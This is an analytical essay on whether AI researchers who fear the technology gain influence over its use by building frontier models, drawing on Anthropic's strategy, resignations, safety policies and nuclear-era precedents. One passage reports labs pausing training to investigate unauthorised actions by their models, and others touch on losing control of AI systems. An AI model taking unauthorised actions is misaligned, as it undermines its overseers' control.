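# Does building frontier capabilities give safety-minded researchers influence over how they are used?

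## What influence over a technology's use means, and how to tell whether building it was the cause

Some people who fear a technology build it anyway. Many AI researchers are doing so now because they expect that whoever builds a powerful technology will have a say in how others use it. Physicists faced a similar choice with the atomic bomb. A safety-minded builder is a person or organisation that develops a technology while believing it could do grave harm, and wants to limit that harm. But building the technology might give them no say in its use, and only make it available sooner and to more people.

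AI researchers usually face this question when they get a job offer or plan to found a company. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2023) answers "it's complicated" in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, and people with nearly the same fears do choose differently. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and announced a move from a grant-making foundation to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to help design the model's character. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after four months there, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone within the decade; Axios reported the terms of the departure in *Scoop* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend),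 replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger stayed, but Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described leaving Hubinger's team for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. These four people largely agree about the danger but seem to disagree about where a worried person can do something about it.

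A frontier capability is one that only a technology's most advanced developers can produce so far. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists three companies competing at the frontier of AI: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and Anthropic. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build large models in the United States. Dozens of companies build them in China, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Many of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

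### Four things that go by the name of influence

Influence over use here means a change in who uses a technology, for what, or under which rules, that would not have happened without the person credited with it. A seat on an advisory board does not meet this definition, nor does a correct warning that nobody acted on. The definition still covers four rather different achievements.

Influence over one's own product is the easiest kind to get. An AI company decides what its model will refuse to do, who may buy access and when a new version goes on sale. Carlsmith's work on the document that sets out Claude's character is an example of this kind of influence. An employee must first persuade the company, and 80,000 Hours advises that hopes of changing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join one. Controlling a product also doesn't give a company control over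 the rest of the field. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow the race on their own and therefore want governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

Influence over other developers means changing what they do. In 2023 Anthropic published a frontier safety policy, a commitment to apply set safeguards when its models reach set levels of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's example "seems to have influenced" them. The caution is justified, because three companies under the same public pressure might have written similar documents without copying one another.

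Influence over laws and standards can reach even rivals who have no wish to copy anyone. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is an attempt at influence, and it succeeds if it leads a government to do something it would not otherwise have done.

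Influence over a state's own use of a technology needs separate treatment, because a government that regulates a technology for everyone else may also want it for itself. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the project that designed the first atomic bombs and afterwards spent five years as the US government's leading adviser on nuclear weapons policy. His career as an adviser ended in 1954, after he had recommended against developing thermonuclear bombs a thousand times more powerful (von Hippel, 2024). His leading part in designing the bomb did not give him lasting influence over the arsenal.

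### The levers a builder can pull

A lever is the particular thing that lets a builder affect use. There are four that matter, and each has an everyday counterpart.

Expert standing is influence that comes from knowing something others don't. A town council might ask a structural engineer whether to close a bridge, for example, but it can ignore the advice. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were using this kind of influence. They are insiders, whose standing comes from having invented the technology or from working where others make it.

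Property and contract rights can give someone influence over how a thing is used, as when a landlord's lease forbids smoking. In technology, the equivalent is a patent or a use restriction, which is a term in a licence, contract or policy that forbids certain uses. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction and by 1934 had anticipated its use in explosives. AI Impacts, a research project that has collected such episodes, records that Szilard offered the patent to the British War Office on condition of secrecy, and that the British had accepted it by 1936. This influence was limited because a British patent could not stop a laboratory in Berlin.

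A technology's design can affect how people use it even if they never read the rules. For example, an AI company can train a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack. This works only as long as nobody else can remove the safeguard. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can strip the guardrails from open-weight models.

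Researchers can influence how a technology is used by refusing to work on it, as a plumber might refuse to make an illegal gas connection. Refusal stops the work if nobody else will do it. Coxon's departure can hardly have slowed Anthropic much by itself, but it had more effect as expert testimony. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. The testimony carried weight partly because refusing cost Coxon money. Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested and, as Axios reported, said that there was nothing left to gain from a higher valuation of the company.

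Ways to influence a technology's use differ in how much they depend on building it. Only someone who makes or owns the technology can patent or design it. Refusal works only if the person refusing has something others want. Expert standing is harder to classify, because people can gain it by building the technology, by studying it from outside, or by building it for a while and leaving.

### Telling whether the building mattered

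To judge whether a builder's work gave the builder influence, one needs answers to six questions:

1. What did the builders want?
2. What happened to the use they cared about?
3. What would probably have happened without them?
4. Did people who never built the technology achieve as much?
5. How long did the effect last?
6. What did the builders' work do to diffusion, the spread of the technology to people whom its builders do not control?

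Even the question about aims can be hard to answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* revisits Robert Gilpin's 1962 book, which sorts the American atomic scientists into three schools: control, finite containment and infinite containment. A policy that one school counted as a success could be a defeat for another, so the claim that "the scientists failed" is unclear unless it specifies which scientists.

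The period over which influence is judged matters nearly as much. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis which holds that Szilard and other scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, failed to influence decisions about it. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* agrees that the physicists' early efforts failed, but credits physicists with helping to win limits on nuclear testing and missile defences during the Cold War and after. These accounts are compatible, because the verdict depends on whether the assessment ends in 1945 or covers the decades that followed. Over the longer period, however, it is less clear that physicists had influence because they had built the bomb.

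The comparison with outsiders therefore matters, but it needs some care. *What should you do next?*, by 80,000 Hours, tells staff at frontier companies that they have rare influence which may disappear soon, and gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees' complaints about the company's political activities led it to make clarifications and commitments. The other two are former employees: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to co-write a widely read forecast called *AI 2027*. Their standing came partly from having worked at OpenAI, which supports the idea that building helps, but they used it after leaving, which is evidence against the idea that one has to stay. Neither example shows what an equally able person who had never joined would have achieved, which would be the most useful comparison.

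What would have happened without the builders depends on whether the whole company is missing or only one employee. Carlsmith separates the effect of Anthropic's existence from the effect of one more person working there, and says the second could be good even if the first were bad. Comparing the current AI landscape with and without Anthropic, Carlsmith feels worse about the version without it, but would like to be more certain. For a single employee, 80,000 Hours thinks the common argument that someone else would have taken the job is weak. It argues that a company has some reason to expect better work from the applicant it picks than from the next one, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest talent is scarce.

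One rough measure of diffusion is lead time, which is how long a builder has a capability before others can match it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap is wider in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor reported in August that the UK institute estimated it at four to seven.

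A short lead over rivals weakens both the case against a company for building a capability and the company's claim to have influenced its use. Suppose rivals would have reached the capability four months later whatever the leading company did. Then the company brought its arrival forward by only four months, and its use restriction delayed a patient wrongdoer by no more than that. A company that excuses its building because rivals were about to do the same therefore cannot claim much for its restriction, unless it can show an effect that outlasted its lead, such as a law or a practice that rivals kept up. But rivals might have taken far longer without a leader to learn from, since they hire its staff and train on its models' output. The measured gap shows only how fast they catch up once a leader exists, so the leader may have done more to spread the technology than a four-month gap suggests.

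### Why the counterfactuals stay uncertain

We can't observe how the 1940s would have gone without Szilard, and there are few comparable episodes. AI Impacts looked for cases in which people acted early against a novel technological risk. It assessed how well each case fits that description, but left the question of whether the effort worked for later. With so few cases, reclassifying one can change the overall conclusion.

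The cases people cite are the famous ones, which makes them a poor sample. An engineer who quietly talked an employer out of a dangerous product leaves no story behind, and neither does one whose warnings had no effect. Two episodes are often cited as successes: Szilard's efforts and the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together in the laboratory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, thought both reputations doubtful enough to need checking, and in 2015 it published studies by Katja Grace to find out whether the basic stories were true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents the Szilard study.

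For its companion on Asilomar, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces, Grace conducted four interviews, two of them with Paul Berg and David Baltimore, biologists who had helped to organise the conference. Any historian would want to talk to them, but they were judging their own work. This is a further problem, because much of the evidence about builders' influence comes from their own papers, recollections and memoirs, and people tend to remember themselves as having made a difference.

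The AI record has the same weakness. Carlsmith disclosed that he showed his essay on joining Anthropic to the company's communications staff before publishing it. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. People who leave also have interests. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, a former employer and Anthropic's chief rival. None of this makes anyone's testimony false, but the companies hold most of the evidence that could correct it. Benton complains that no one outside them can see the frontier, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

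### Restricting a use and preventing control

When a technology has spread to everyone who wants it, whether its builders succeeded depends on what they wanted. Some builders want to restrict a use, such as editing the genes of human embryos or using an AI model to attack a hospital's computers. Others want to stop anyone from controlling the technology. A cryptographer, for example, might want no government to be able to decide which citizens may send private messages.

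Diffusion works against builders who want to restrict a technology's use and helps those who want to prevent anyone from controlling it. Each copy outside the builders' hands is one more place where a restriction can fail, and one more copy that a would-be controller has to find and shut down. Builders have to enforce a restriction against every new holder, but a single release may be enough to prevent control, because nobody can recall what thousands of people have already downloaded. So a case in which builders published their work and got the outcome they wanted is weak evidence that other builders can keep control over how theirs is used.

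Many people hold both aims. Carlsmith wants the world to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until people understand much better how to do it safely. He also worries about authoritarian governments armed with AI, and grants that restraint could worsen extreme concentrations of power. For someone with both fears, an open-weight release that matches the frontier makes one problem worse and may ease the other, and lead time alone doesn't show which effect matters more.

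## The case for building at the frontier in order to have a say

Anthropic has published several versions of the argument for building since 2023. The plainest is in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its model to have. They acknowledge that the company is developing what it thinks might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and they call this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, they would rather have developers who care about safety at the frontier than leave it to those who care less. They also write that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. Their argument therefore compares Anthropic with the companies that would lead if it withdrew, not with a world in which nobody builds powerful AI.

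The argument rests on six claims:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not cautious people build it.
2. A careful developer displaces a careless one.
3. Safety research needs the strongest models.
4. Rivals copy good practice.
5. Governments listen to those who build.
6. Revenue and scarce talent give a company bargaining power.

The claims about rivals, governments and bargaining power are that building at the frontier brings a say in how other people use AI. The claim about safety research concerns access to models, and it can be true even if building gives nobody influence over use. For example, a company could learn how to make AI safe but fail to persuade anyone else to do it.

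### If the technology is coming anyway

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes humanity as entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the reasoning behind this view. AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, and the computing power behind the largest models had been growing tenfold each year. On this view, progress follows from spending, and one company can't stop the others from spending. But several of Anthropic's founders had helped work out the relationship between computing power and performance in 2019, and they then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. Some of the people who say the technology would have come without them helped bring it about, which makes it harder to know how quickly others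 would have developed it.

The claim supports building only if others would have been close behind. Otherwise, holding back could delay critical levels of capability, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even one or two extra years before models reach them could greatly reduce the risk. It would be good evidence for the claim if rivals kept advancing at the same speed when a leading company held back, or if they found the same methods without copying the leader.

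In November 2026, Amodei argued that a halt would be undesirable as well as infeasible, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe safe AI was impossible.

A careful developer also has to displace a careless one, not just add another company to the race. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it rewrote its frontier safety policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks it is a mistake to get responsible companies to slow down alone (*Responsible Scaling Policy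 v3*, 2026). He also doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, in which everyone would rather slow down but nobody wants to go first. If rivals want to race, a careful company that drops out leaves its customers and researchers to them. Seven months later, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, with government support. That plan can work only if enough rivals accept limits or governments impose them.

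To show that a careful company has displaced its rivals, we would need evidence that they lost customers, researchers or computer chips without speeding up in response. Growth in the careful company's revenue isn't enough. Suppose it sells $10 billion of AI services a year. If its customers would otherwise have bought from a careless rival, that rival has $10 billion less to spend on its next model. If they would otherwise have bought nothing, the rival has lost nothing, and it may raise more money and release its models sooner to keep up.

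### Research that needs the strongest models

Anthropic's founders gave safety research as a major reason for the company's existence. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious problems might arise only in models close to human ability, in which case nobody could study them properly in weaker ones. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, so researchers can't test the method on a model too weak to write useful criticism. Researchers also need to see how safety methods behave as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need to study large models to prove it.

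By Anthropic's own account, only part of its safety research needed frontier models. The company planned to deliberately train dangerous traits such as deceptiveness into small models, which researchers could study without much risk. Its early work on interpretability, the study of how neural networks reach their answers, had succeeded on small language models.

By September 2026 Amodei was making a stronger claim for recent models. He said that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, each generation teaches researchers more than the last, partly because it can do more harm, so on research grounds alone there would always be a case for building the next one. He proposes slowing down now, while models are informative but have not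 yet reached critical levels.

Researchers can also study the strongest models without building them. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and by November the company had begun working with them. This weakens the case for a worried researcher to join an AI company. But evaluators still need a company to give them access, so having one willing frontier company has some value if the others would refuse.

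Anthropic hoped that its research would also help if very advanced AI proved impossible to make safe. In that pessimistic scenario, which it described in 2023, its role would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. An example from Karnofsky suggests that such evidence may be hard to get. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against helping novices to make chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects to be in this "grey zone" for a long time. He thinks that a company pausing alone there would mostly seem to be crying wolf, though he allows that a lone pause might someday be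 the best option. A company with the strongest models can therefore have good reasons for caution but still lack the kind of evidence that would persuade a government to act.

### The race to the top

Amodei uses the term "race to the top" to describe how a careful company might change its rivals. The company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition then pushes other companies to adopt it. He does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

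Recruitment is Amodei's main example. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and many joined because of some good practice it was known for. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Other companies can also adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and Amodei expects its public analyses of risk to improve society's oversight of the industry. Fortune (2024) reported an early sign of competition over safety when the researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI for much the same job at Anthropic. Experienced researchers could reportedly earn up to $10 million at the time, but pay no longer seemed to be the only attraction.

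This mechanism should work best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can adopt without much sacrifice. A company might publish a safety policy to avoid losing a good researcher, but it is unlikely to delay its best model for a year for the same reason. Karnofsky similarly wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", because he thinks burdensome rules with small benefits provoke a backlash against safety generally.

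Recruits and rivals also have to believe that the careful company is sincere. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an interviewer told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission marketing. Constantin reports in *I take responsibility* (2026) that Amodei defended the company in October 2026 by citing decisions to forgo revenue, in which it held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. If Amodei's account is right, these decisions are decent evidence of sincerity. But they changed only how Anthropic sold its own product, and a race to the top needs other companies to make similar choices. Rivals might even see the lost sales as a reason not to. Still, CA23, a pseudonymous critic who considers the strategy deeply flawed, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors'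 safety practices.

Amodei concedes that although a company has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead of them, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic used to handle this partly by keeping its best work private. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing models only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By November 2026 Amodei was writing about giving up "substantial chunks" of a commercial lead. He adds that a company can start a race to the top without leading, though less powerfully. If a close follower could get most of the effect, there would be little reason to accept the acceleration that comes with leading.

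### A hearing from governments, and the money to get one

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea behind Anthropic's frontier safety policy, and one of his aims was to make regulation easier. If several large developers already use a safeguard, legislators can see that it is practical, and companies will have a harder time claiming that it is impossible. He hoped that strong political will would turn these voluntary practices into a legal minimum, though they might be the best that anyone could get if political will was weak.

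Carlsmith thinks AI companies are unusually well placed to show how to test for danger, share evidence of it credibly and support regulation. A company that warns about its own product is usually speaking against its commercial interests, so a government has more reason to believe it. Amodei is trying to use this position. In November he proposed legislation that would require audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also listed steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily.

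However, governments also listen to careless builders. If governments listen to companies because those companies build AI, they may listen to one that opposes a safety law as readily as to one that supports it. The best evidence that a careful builder made the difference would be a rule that it asked for, that its rivals resisted, and that academics and campaigners had failed to win without its help.

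Commercial success is supposed to strengthen this influence. Askell and colleagues call it central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more effect on policy and industry norms. CA23 agrees that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. But a supplier that needs a large customer's money to train its next model may have to drop a use restriction it could otherwise insist on. Even a supplier that insists influences use only if the customer accepts the restriction instead of buying from someone else. 80,000 Hours also warns that the frontier companies all face the same commercial pressure to build quickly, which will push them to behave more alike.

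### Why individual staff might have power of their own

Employees may have some influence even if their company has little. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist in early 2025, argues that technical staff have more power over AI than people assume, and that chief executives have less. An AI expert had told the writer that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but few people could extend the best models' capabilities, and standout researchers received $5 million or more a year. The work can require a doctoral-level background, which takes years to acquire, so a company that ignores its researchers can't quickly replace them.

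Staff use much of this power in their everyday work. They help decide which features a company builds first, how it tests a new model and whom it hires, and they can refuse work they think is wrong. They also have less pride at stake than their leaders and less reason to put the share price above everything else, so they may be quicker to admit a problem. The writer suggests that they organise to win a board representative or a works council that advises executives, but concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release. Leaders control the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars needed to train a model, and other people will replace staff who resign. Staff probably have this power mainly when many of them act together.

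80,000 Hours recommends that people worried about AI consider some roles at frontier companies in safety research, governance and security, where they may get access to stronger models, more computing power and closer contact with the people whose decisions they want to improve. It advises them to avoid most other roles, from making models more powerful to sales and marketing, unless they greatly trust the company's leaders. It argues that most jobs at a frontier company mainly speed up AI and so leave everyone less time to reduce the risks. It finds this argument very powerful but not always decisive. For example, slower progress now could make later progress faster and more dangerous if computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

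Following 80,000 Hours' advice makes it hard to have the power that Brookings describes. Companies would be hurt most by losing the people who can push the frontier forward, and 80,000 Hours tells worried readers to be wary of that work. A safety researcher may be just as hard to replace, but the company's next product probably depends less on that person. Someone who wants bargaining power may therefore have to speed up AI to get it.

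Refusing is also difficult for people who can't afford to leave. 80,000 Hours says that pay at these companies often rewards people for staying. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep savings and friends outside the company and to be ready to quit.

Carlsmith took some of these precautions. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he negotiated the freedom to write about AI otherwise, and he would treat losing it as a strong reason to leave. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. He accepted that he was adding to a concentration of safety researchers at one company, which he considers a real concern. He names Hubinger as someone whose safety work could be worthwhile even if Anthropic did harm overall. That would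 help explain how Hubinger can stay while admitting that the company has no plan yet.

Staff keep their bargaining power only as long as companies need them. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If AI systems take over research that only a few people could once do, a company will lose much less when one of those people quits.

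## The case against, the middle view, and where they part

Most critics of Anthropic's bet share its founders' fear of AI, and many of them think its staff are sincere. They object that building costs more than its supporters admit and achieves less. They make four claims:

1. A careful company adds to the race.
2. Investors, customers and states end up deciding how people use the technology.
3. Insiders' views drift towards their employer's interest.
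4. Safety work makes risky products acceptable.

### Adding to the race

In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin writes that Anthropic's participation "makes everyone fall dead sooner and with a higher probability". Part of Samin's objection is that dozens of people work on making Anthropic's models more capable because they believe the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and that they wouldn't do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If so, a careful company persuades some people to do dangerous work they would otherwise have refused, as well as taking researchers from careless companies. Samin objects to capability work, but has no strong view on whether people should do alignment research at Anthropic.

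The other part is about rivals. Even a company unconcerned about catastrophe would normally delay a product to fix bugs and security holes, but it will delay less if a competitor might launch first. Pauses are hard to sustain under this pressure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. OpenAI nevertheless began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. A few days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

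Defenders reply that the race would be about as fast without Anthropic. They also argue that if worried people stay away, frontier companies will hire people who worry less instead.

The two sides may be right about different periods. When Anthropic's founders trained GPT-3, few organisations were building language models that large, so a small group could speed up the technology's development considerably. The field is now crowded, and one company's withdrawal would probably matter less. But the early builders helped to crowd the field, so its current state doesn't excuse them.

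### Who ends up deciding

A company that needs billions of dollars for its next model has to convince investors and suppliers of computing power that it will earn the money back. They have little reason to fund a company that might refuse to release what they paid for when they could fund its rival. Even sincere founders will lose their funding and fall behind if they put safety too far ahead of profit. The companies still at the frontier will therefore be those that behaved much like everyone else.

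Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reports that its valuation could approach $2 trillion. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but, as Stanciuc points out, did not call it fake. Coxon also thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

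Defenders can answer that a company with many willing investors can risk disappointing some of them, and that customers often want what safety researchers want. Executives at both companies say that more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better, although their failures can be more severe. Companies that sell shares also have a legal duty to tell investors about serious risks. These are fair points about problems that customers or shareholders would notice and pay to avoid, but they are less reassuring about a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

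States are a harder problem, because a government can do more than take its money elsewhere. Burja and Lerangis studied the wartime atomic scientists and concluded, in a passage that Langosco quotes, that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". They think an adviser with prestige, relevant expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people may still be ignored.

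Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) explains that Szilard expected to gain authority over nuclear technology by understanding it better than anyone else, but officials thought his expertise covered how to make a bomb, not whether to drop one. The essay contrasts him with Vannevar Bush, an engineer turned administrator who won control of America's wartime weapons research. Bush understood how Washington worked and had well-organised colleagues. He also generally left policy to generals and statesmen, so he gained control over development partly by not asking for control over use. This makes him an awkward precedent for researchers who want a say in how the capabilities they build are used.

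Langosco accepts a weaker version of the thesis, that people who want influence must understand the institutions they work with well, but is not fully convinced that only decision-makers can count on having influence. A reader replied with counterexamples, including the Asilomar conference and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The reader doubted that the experts in these cases had more influence than Szilard, and thought governments' interests coincided a bit more with what the experts recommended. If this is right, expert advice works best when a state has little to lose by taking it, which is seldom the case with a powerful weapon.

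The thesis also gives worried researchers a reason to found AI companies, where they would make the decisions themselves instead of advising people who might not listen. Palladium discusses what might have happened if Szilard had had his own organisation for building the bomb. He might have kept control of the technology, or he might have "simply lost a bigger fight". Anthropic is a rough test of this question, because its founders do have their own organisation.

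### Whether insiders' views drift

People rarely notice their opinions shifting to suit their employer. In a comment under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, someone who owns equity in Anthropic lists pressures on their own judgement: their social circle, a stable high-status job, a fear of hurting people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know. They are confident that their equity adds only a tiny fraction to these pressures. If they are right, giving up the shares would leave most of the bias in place.

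Critics say Anthropic's frontier safety policy has drifted. GovAI records that the company originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic moved away from pausing unilaterally. One critic, commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that on more than a dozen occasions Anthropic employees compared the policy to Ulysses having himself bound to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The critic argues that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

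Karnofsky answers that he always expected a policy of such a new kind to change dramatically. He had also written publicly in favour of escape clauses, which would let a company stop complying if a rival that ignored the rules was close to building more capable models. Some critics say that people chose careers because of the original promise, but Karnofsky has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and has long criticised Anthropic, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that the company should never have published it. He and Karnofsky therefore seem to agree that the promise was a poor one. The remaining dispute is over whether Anthropic's staff should have let others rely on it.

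We can't tell from this episode whether Anthropic's leaders learned something or gave in to pressure, because either would have led them to drop an expensive promise. A change of mind that cost the company a lot of money would be better evidence against drift.

Drift doesn't seem to have made insiders complacent about the danger. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of AI at 10%. So if insiders' views have drifted, the change is probably in what they think should be done about the danger. Someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and still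 conclude at every stage that the best response is to build the next model.

A worried employee can guard against this by writing down, before joining, what would make them quit. It helps to choose conditions the employer can't change. A commitment to leave if the company breaks its safety policy offers little protection when the company can rewrite the policy first.

### Making risky products acceptable

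Safety research can make a product easier to sell. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei, Leike and several colleagues published a way of training AI systems on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. They hoped it would help people give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that continued any text into ChatGPT, which answered questions politely and started a commercial boom. Christiano has defended the work and thinks it did little harm.

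A safeguard makes a product less dangerous if the company would have released the product anyway, but if customers would have rejected the product without it, the safeguard is part of the reason the product is on sale. Most safety research probably has some of both effects, and the second is especially likely when the research also makes a model more useful. Marks says that researchers still have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Such methods may satisfy customers long before they can control a very powerful system.

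Critics also think that company safety policies make the public and legislators too comfortable. One commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* estimates that around 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding moved towards testing models for dangerous abilities and getting companies to promise safeguards in response. The commenter would rather have put that effort into persuading governments to slow AI down directly. A METR employee disputes part of this, saying only two or three of METR's current staff had full-time jobs in technical AI safety before they joined.

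Karnofsky doubts that the alternative would have worked. He admits that there has been far less political will to slow AI down than he hoped, but thinks this counts even more against campaigning for an immediate pause. Still, according to GovAI, the policies served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Another critic objects to treating political will as something AI companies can't change, and argues that there might be more of it if the head of a leading company said loudly that a pause was possible and desirable. This is a good objection to the claim that builders must adapt to a public that won't support restraint, because the same builders claim to have unusual influence over what the public and governments believe.

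### The middle view

A third view, between these two, is that a builder's influence depends on what kind of leverage it has and how long that leverage lasts. A patent lasts about twenty years, but a technical lead may last only a few months, and a threat to resign works only while the researchers making it are hard to replace. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a particular builder will still have leverage when the decision it cares about comes up than to ask whether building gives people influence in general.

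Those decisions often come up late. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma partly supports building, because builders see what a technology can do before other people and can act while it is still easy to change. But Karnofsky's long wait for firm evidence about biological weapons suggests that even builders may not know enough at that stage.

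Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and correct. For an AI company, this might mean running a model on its own computers, where it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong, instead of releasing the weights, which it can't take back.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A complaint has more force if the person making it might leave, but someone who has left can no longer complain from inside. The people who care most about quality often leave first, and the organisation then loses the critics most likely to improve it, which is a reason for worried researchers to stay.

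Hirschman also saw a danger in staying. Writing about American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign, he noticed that the more dangerous a policy becomes, the easier it is for insiders to believe they must stay to prevent something worse. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone can always give this reason for staying. Coxon's departure was both exit and voice, because the post announcing it had more than 115 million views within days, Axios reported. But each person can resign like that only once, and such resignations probably have less effect each time someone repeats them.

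The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates behaviour alongside law, social norms and markets. Software can be more effective than law because it can prevent someone from copying a film, for example, while a law can only threaten punishment afterwards. But Lessig also warned that governments can control people by pressuring the companies that write their software, and thought this would be harder with open code, which users can change. A builder who wants to restrict use therefore needs to keep control of the design, but that control makes it easier for a state to restrict use by pressuring the builder.

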